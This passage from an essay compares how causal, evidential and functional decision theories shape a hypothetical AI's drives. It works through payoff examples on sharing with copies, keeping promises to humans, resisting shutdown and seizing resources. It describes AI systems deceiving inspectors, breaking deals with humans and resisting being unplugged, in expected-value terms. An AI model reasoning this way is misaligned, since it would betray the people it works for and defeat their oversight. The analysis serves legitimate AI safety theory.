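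The causal machine becomes trustworthy by giving itself a new goal of keeping its promises, while the functional machine does so without changing its original goal of making paperclips. Depending on how the causal machine words its new goal, it may keep promises even to someone who could never have predicted what it would do.

### Sharing with a copy

Two similar machines now want the same supply of metal. Each can share or fight, and the first machine's payoffs are as follows:

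| | Other shares | Other fights |
|---|---|---|
| Machine shares | 3 | 0 |
| Machine fights | 4 | 1 |

A causal machine fights, because fighting gets it one more clip than sharing whatever the other does. An evidential machine shares when the chance m that the two choices match exceeds 2/3, because sharing is worth 3m clips and fighting is worth m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 3m.

The match need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein say it seems prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will take the same action 90% of the time, in reply to the objection that people seldom meet identical copies of themselves. With the payoffs here, a 90% match makes sharing worth 2.7 and fighting worth 1.3.

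A functional machine wants to know where the match comes from. Let k be the chance that the other machine's choice comes from the same decision procedure. Otherwise, the other shares with some fixed probability q. Then

value of sharing = 3k + 3q(1 − k),

value of fighting = 1 + 3q(1 − k).

The terms with q are the same in both lines, so the functional machine shares when k exceeds 1/3. With an exact copy, k is 1 and sharing wins by 3 to 1. Two systems with only similar training are harder to judge. They might match most of the time because they share a method of reasoning, or because they picked up the same aggressive habit, and there is no agreed method for deciding how much of the match to count.

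The conflict arises only if each machine wants clips of its own. Two copies of a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible in the universe would add their payoffs together. If the other copy shares, sharing makes 6 clips in total and fighting makes 4. If the other fights, the totals are 4 and 2. Sharing is better in both cases, so even copies that use the causal rule share. The usual paperclip maximizer therefore has no reason to fight its duplicates under any of the three rules, but machines that each care about their own reward, or whose goals have drifted apart, might.

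Causal machines with opposed goals might also find a practical way around the problem. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that two superintelligences could jointly supervise the building of a third that both trusted, then hand over power to it in small steps until it could carry out their deal.

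### Would the restraint extend to humans?

A machine that uses evidential or functional decision theory might not show humans the restraint it shows a copy of itself, because humans do not run its decision procedure and may be poor at predicting it. There are serious arguments on both sides.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. It promises that if they let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future they would like. Keeping the promise would mean giving up a great deal, and by then nobody could punish the AI for breaking it. They think the AI could have a reason to keep the promise only if people had been able to tell whether an AI would keep such a promise, and would have refused to release one that wouldn't.

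The pool calculation supports them as long as humans predict badly. If humans are right only 55% of the time, honoring the deal is worth 0.55 × 70 = 38.5 clips and seizing is worth 0.45 × 99 = 44.55, so even a machine that uses functional decision theory plans to seize.

Inspectors with a good average record might not help either. Suppose human inspectors approve 90% of honest machines and catch 90% of crude cheats, but one machine is clever enough to pass for honest. Its chance of approval is 90% whatever it intends, so honoring the deal is worth 63 clips to it and seizing is worth 89.1. This machine's choice depends on whether the inspectors would have treated it differently if it had been going to keep its word.

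The machine could offer tools for reading its mind, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people could not tell whether the tools worked. They compare people to a used-car buyer who cannot tell a working car from a broken one, and whom a salesman might cheat even if he is honest with mechanics. Even a sincere promise might fail, because a weak AI may be wrong about what it will decide once it is far more intelligent.

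They do expect superintelligences to make deals with each other, because each could read the other's mind. FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its partner will, cooperates with another FairBot even if the two are written in different programming languages. PrudentBot also cooperates with partners that provably cooperate with it, but it exploits certain "suckers", such as programs that cooperate with everyone. A human who shared with every machine would look like one of these. In the game over the metal, a functional machine would get 4 clips by fighting such a person and only 3 by sharing.

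Yudkowsky and Soares note that classical game theory already predicted that a superintelligence would break its promises to humans. Their more elaborate analysis kept that prediction but changed what they expected superintelligences to do to each other. If they are right, the choice between causal and functional decision theory matters a great deal for relations among machines but does not affect the outcome that most worries readers of Omohundro and Bostrom.

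One reason to answer yes is that prediction can be useful without being perfect. Soares and Fallenstein describe programmers who can predict an AI's choice with 90% accuracy, well above the 59% that the pool requires. People who can copy a machine, test it repeatedly and examine its workings might reach that level while its abilities are still modest. The argument is much weaker if the machine will later become something its makers cannot understand, because they would need to predict what that later version will do.

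An evidential machine might have a different reason to spare humans, one that does not require them to predict anything. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* says that a very large universe probably contains many similar agents, and the machine might extend the paperclip agent's reasoning about the distant staple maker to them. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* says that a person's choices might correlate with those of distant people who hold other values. A machine that reasoned this way might spare humans to please distant beings who care about creatures like them.

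Suppose that the machine would make a million fewer clips if it spared Earth, and that 1,000 distant civilizations who would want Earth spared could each make 10,000 clips. If the machine's decision to spare Earth raises by 20 percentage points the probability that each of them makes those clips, it can expect 1,000 × 10,000 × 0.2 = 2 million more clips, so it spares Earth. If the increase is only 5 points, it can expect 500,000 more, so it takes Earth. A causal machine counts none of these clips, and a functional machine counts them only to the extent that the distant decisions depend on its own procedure.

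DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with others who share their values than with those who don't. A paperclip maximizer's decision would then be evidence mainly about other paperclip maximizers, which would be making clips anyway. His argument is chiefly about humans and early AIs, but he thinks it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. If it does, the increase in the example is likely to be closer to 5 points than to 20, or even below 5.

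The machine might also suspect that it is living in a simulation, a possibility Bostrom raises in a footnote. Suppose it assigns probability q to being in a simulation whose builders would reward it with 20 million clips for sparing humans, while sparing them in the real world would lose it a million clips. It does best to spare them if 20q > 1 − q, or q greater than about 5%. A causal machine makes the same calculation because it does not know which world its action will affect, so this reason for restraint does not favor any decision theory. It also depends on the machine believing that the builders would reward kindness to humans rather than something else.

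Changing the decision rule seems unlikely to make a superintelligence show restraint toward humans if its makers released it without being able to tell what it was thinking. Restraint is more plausible in a weaker machine under close study, though much of it would come from the threat of shutdown, which works under every decision rule. A machine that used causal decision theory and had made promise-keeping a final goal might even treat humans better than one that used functional decision theory and kept its original goal.

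### Information, and the cases side by side

The drive to acquire information follows the same pattern. With a free and perfect forecast of the power supply, the paperclip maker would buy its battery only when it needed one. It would make 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 99 = 99.7 clips on average instead of 99, so the forecast is worth 0.7 clips under every rule. The value of news about the pool, by contrast, depends on the rule. An evidential machine that could settle its choice without looking would give up as many as 66.5 − 4.95 = 61.55 clips to avoid the news. Causal and functional machines would give up nothing to get it or avoid it, because it would not change what they do.

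In the table, a "partner" is someone who examines the machine's decision procedure and is right 95% of the time. Each copy wants clips of its own.

| Drive | Setting | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Power may fail | Buys battery | Buys battery | Buys battery |
| Self-preservation | Operators screened it for accepting shutdown | Resists | Resists | Accepts |
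| Resources | Partner's pool already seen | Seizes | Seizes | Honors deal |
| Resources | Partner's pool not yet seen | Plans to seize | Honors deal | Honors deal |
| Resources | Metal contested with an exact copy | Fights | Shares | Shares |
| Goal preservation | Technician offers a staple goal | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Goal preservation | Partner about to make its prediction | Rewrites goal | Rewrites goal | Keeps goal |
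| Information | Forecast of the power supply | Wants it | Wants it | Wants it |
| Information | News of the partner's pool | Indifferent | Avoids it | Indifferent |

The rules agree in the rows where nothing predicts or copies the machine. In every other row, at least one rule recommends a different action, so the claim that the decision rule is irrelevant to the drives is false as a general claim about behavior. These cases are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often a real machine would face one.

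### Wanting resources and taking them

Although the three machines act differently, they agree about what is worth having. All of them would rather have the pool than not, and would rather be running than never have been started. The functional machine honors the deal to get more clips. Its policy brings in 66.5 on average, while a machine that would seize the pool gets 4.95, so its restraint doesn't show a weaker drive to acquire resources.

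Bostrom says that convergent reasons do not make an agent's behavior easy to predict, because a superintelligence might pursue the same instrumental values in ways that humans would never think of. We can predict that it would pursue those values, but "not the specific actions" it would take. He has ingenious plans and undiscovered physics in mind, though the point applies equally to a machine that gains resources by leaving someone else's alone.

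Omohundro's claim that a chess robot will resist being unplugged is about a specific act, so it is more sensitive to a change in the decision rule. The claim follows from the value of staying on only if resisting is how the robot stays on. That is true for a robot that is already running and was never screened for whether it would resist. If its operators did screen it beforehand, the claim holds on the causal and evidential readings but fails on the functional one.

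A cooperative machine is still not safe to rely on. Bostrom warns against treating instrumental reasons as a guarantee of good conduct, because an agent that cooperates for the sake of its goal will stop when cooperation no longer serves that goal. The decision rule affects when that happens. A causal machine that has not changed its goals may keep a deal as long as others can punish it for breaking it. An evidential machine that nobody can punish may keep its side until it learns that the other party has already delivered. A functional machine may keep its side even after learning this, but it has no reason to do so if the other party would have delivered anyway.
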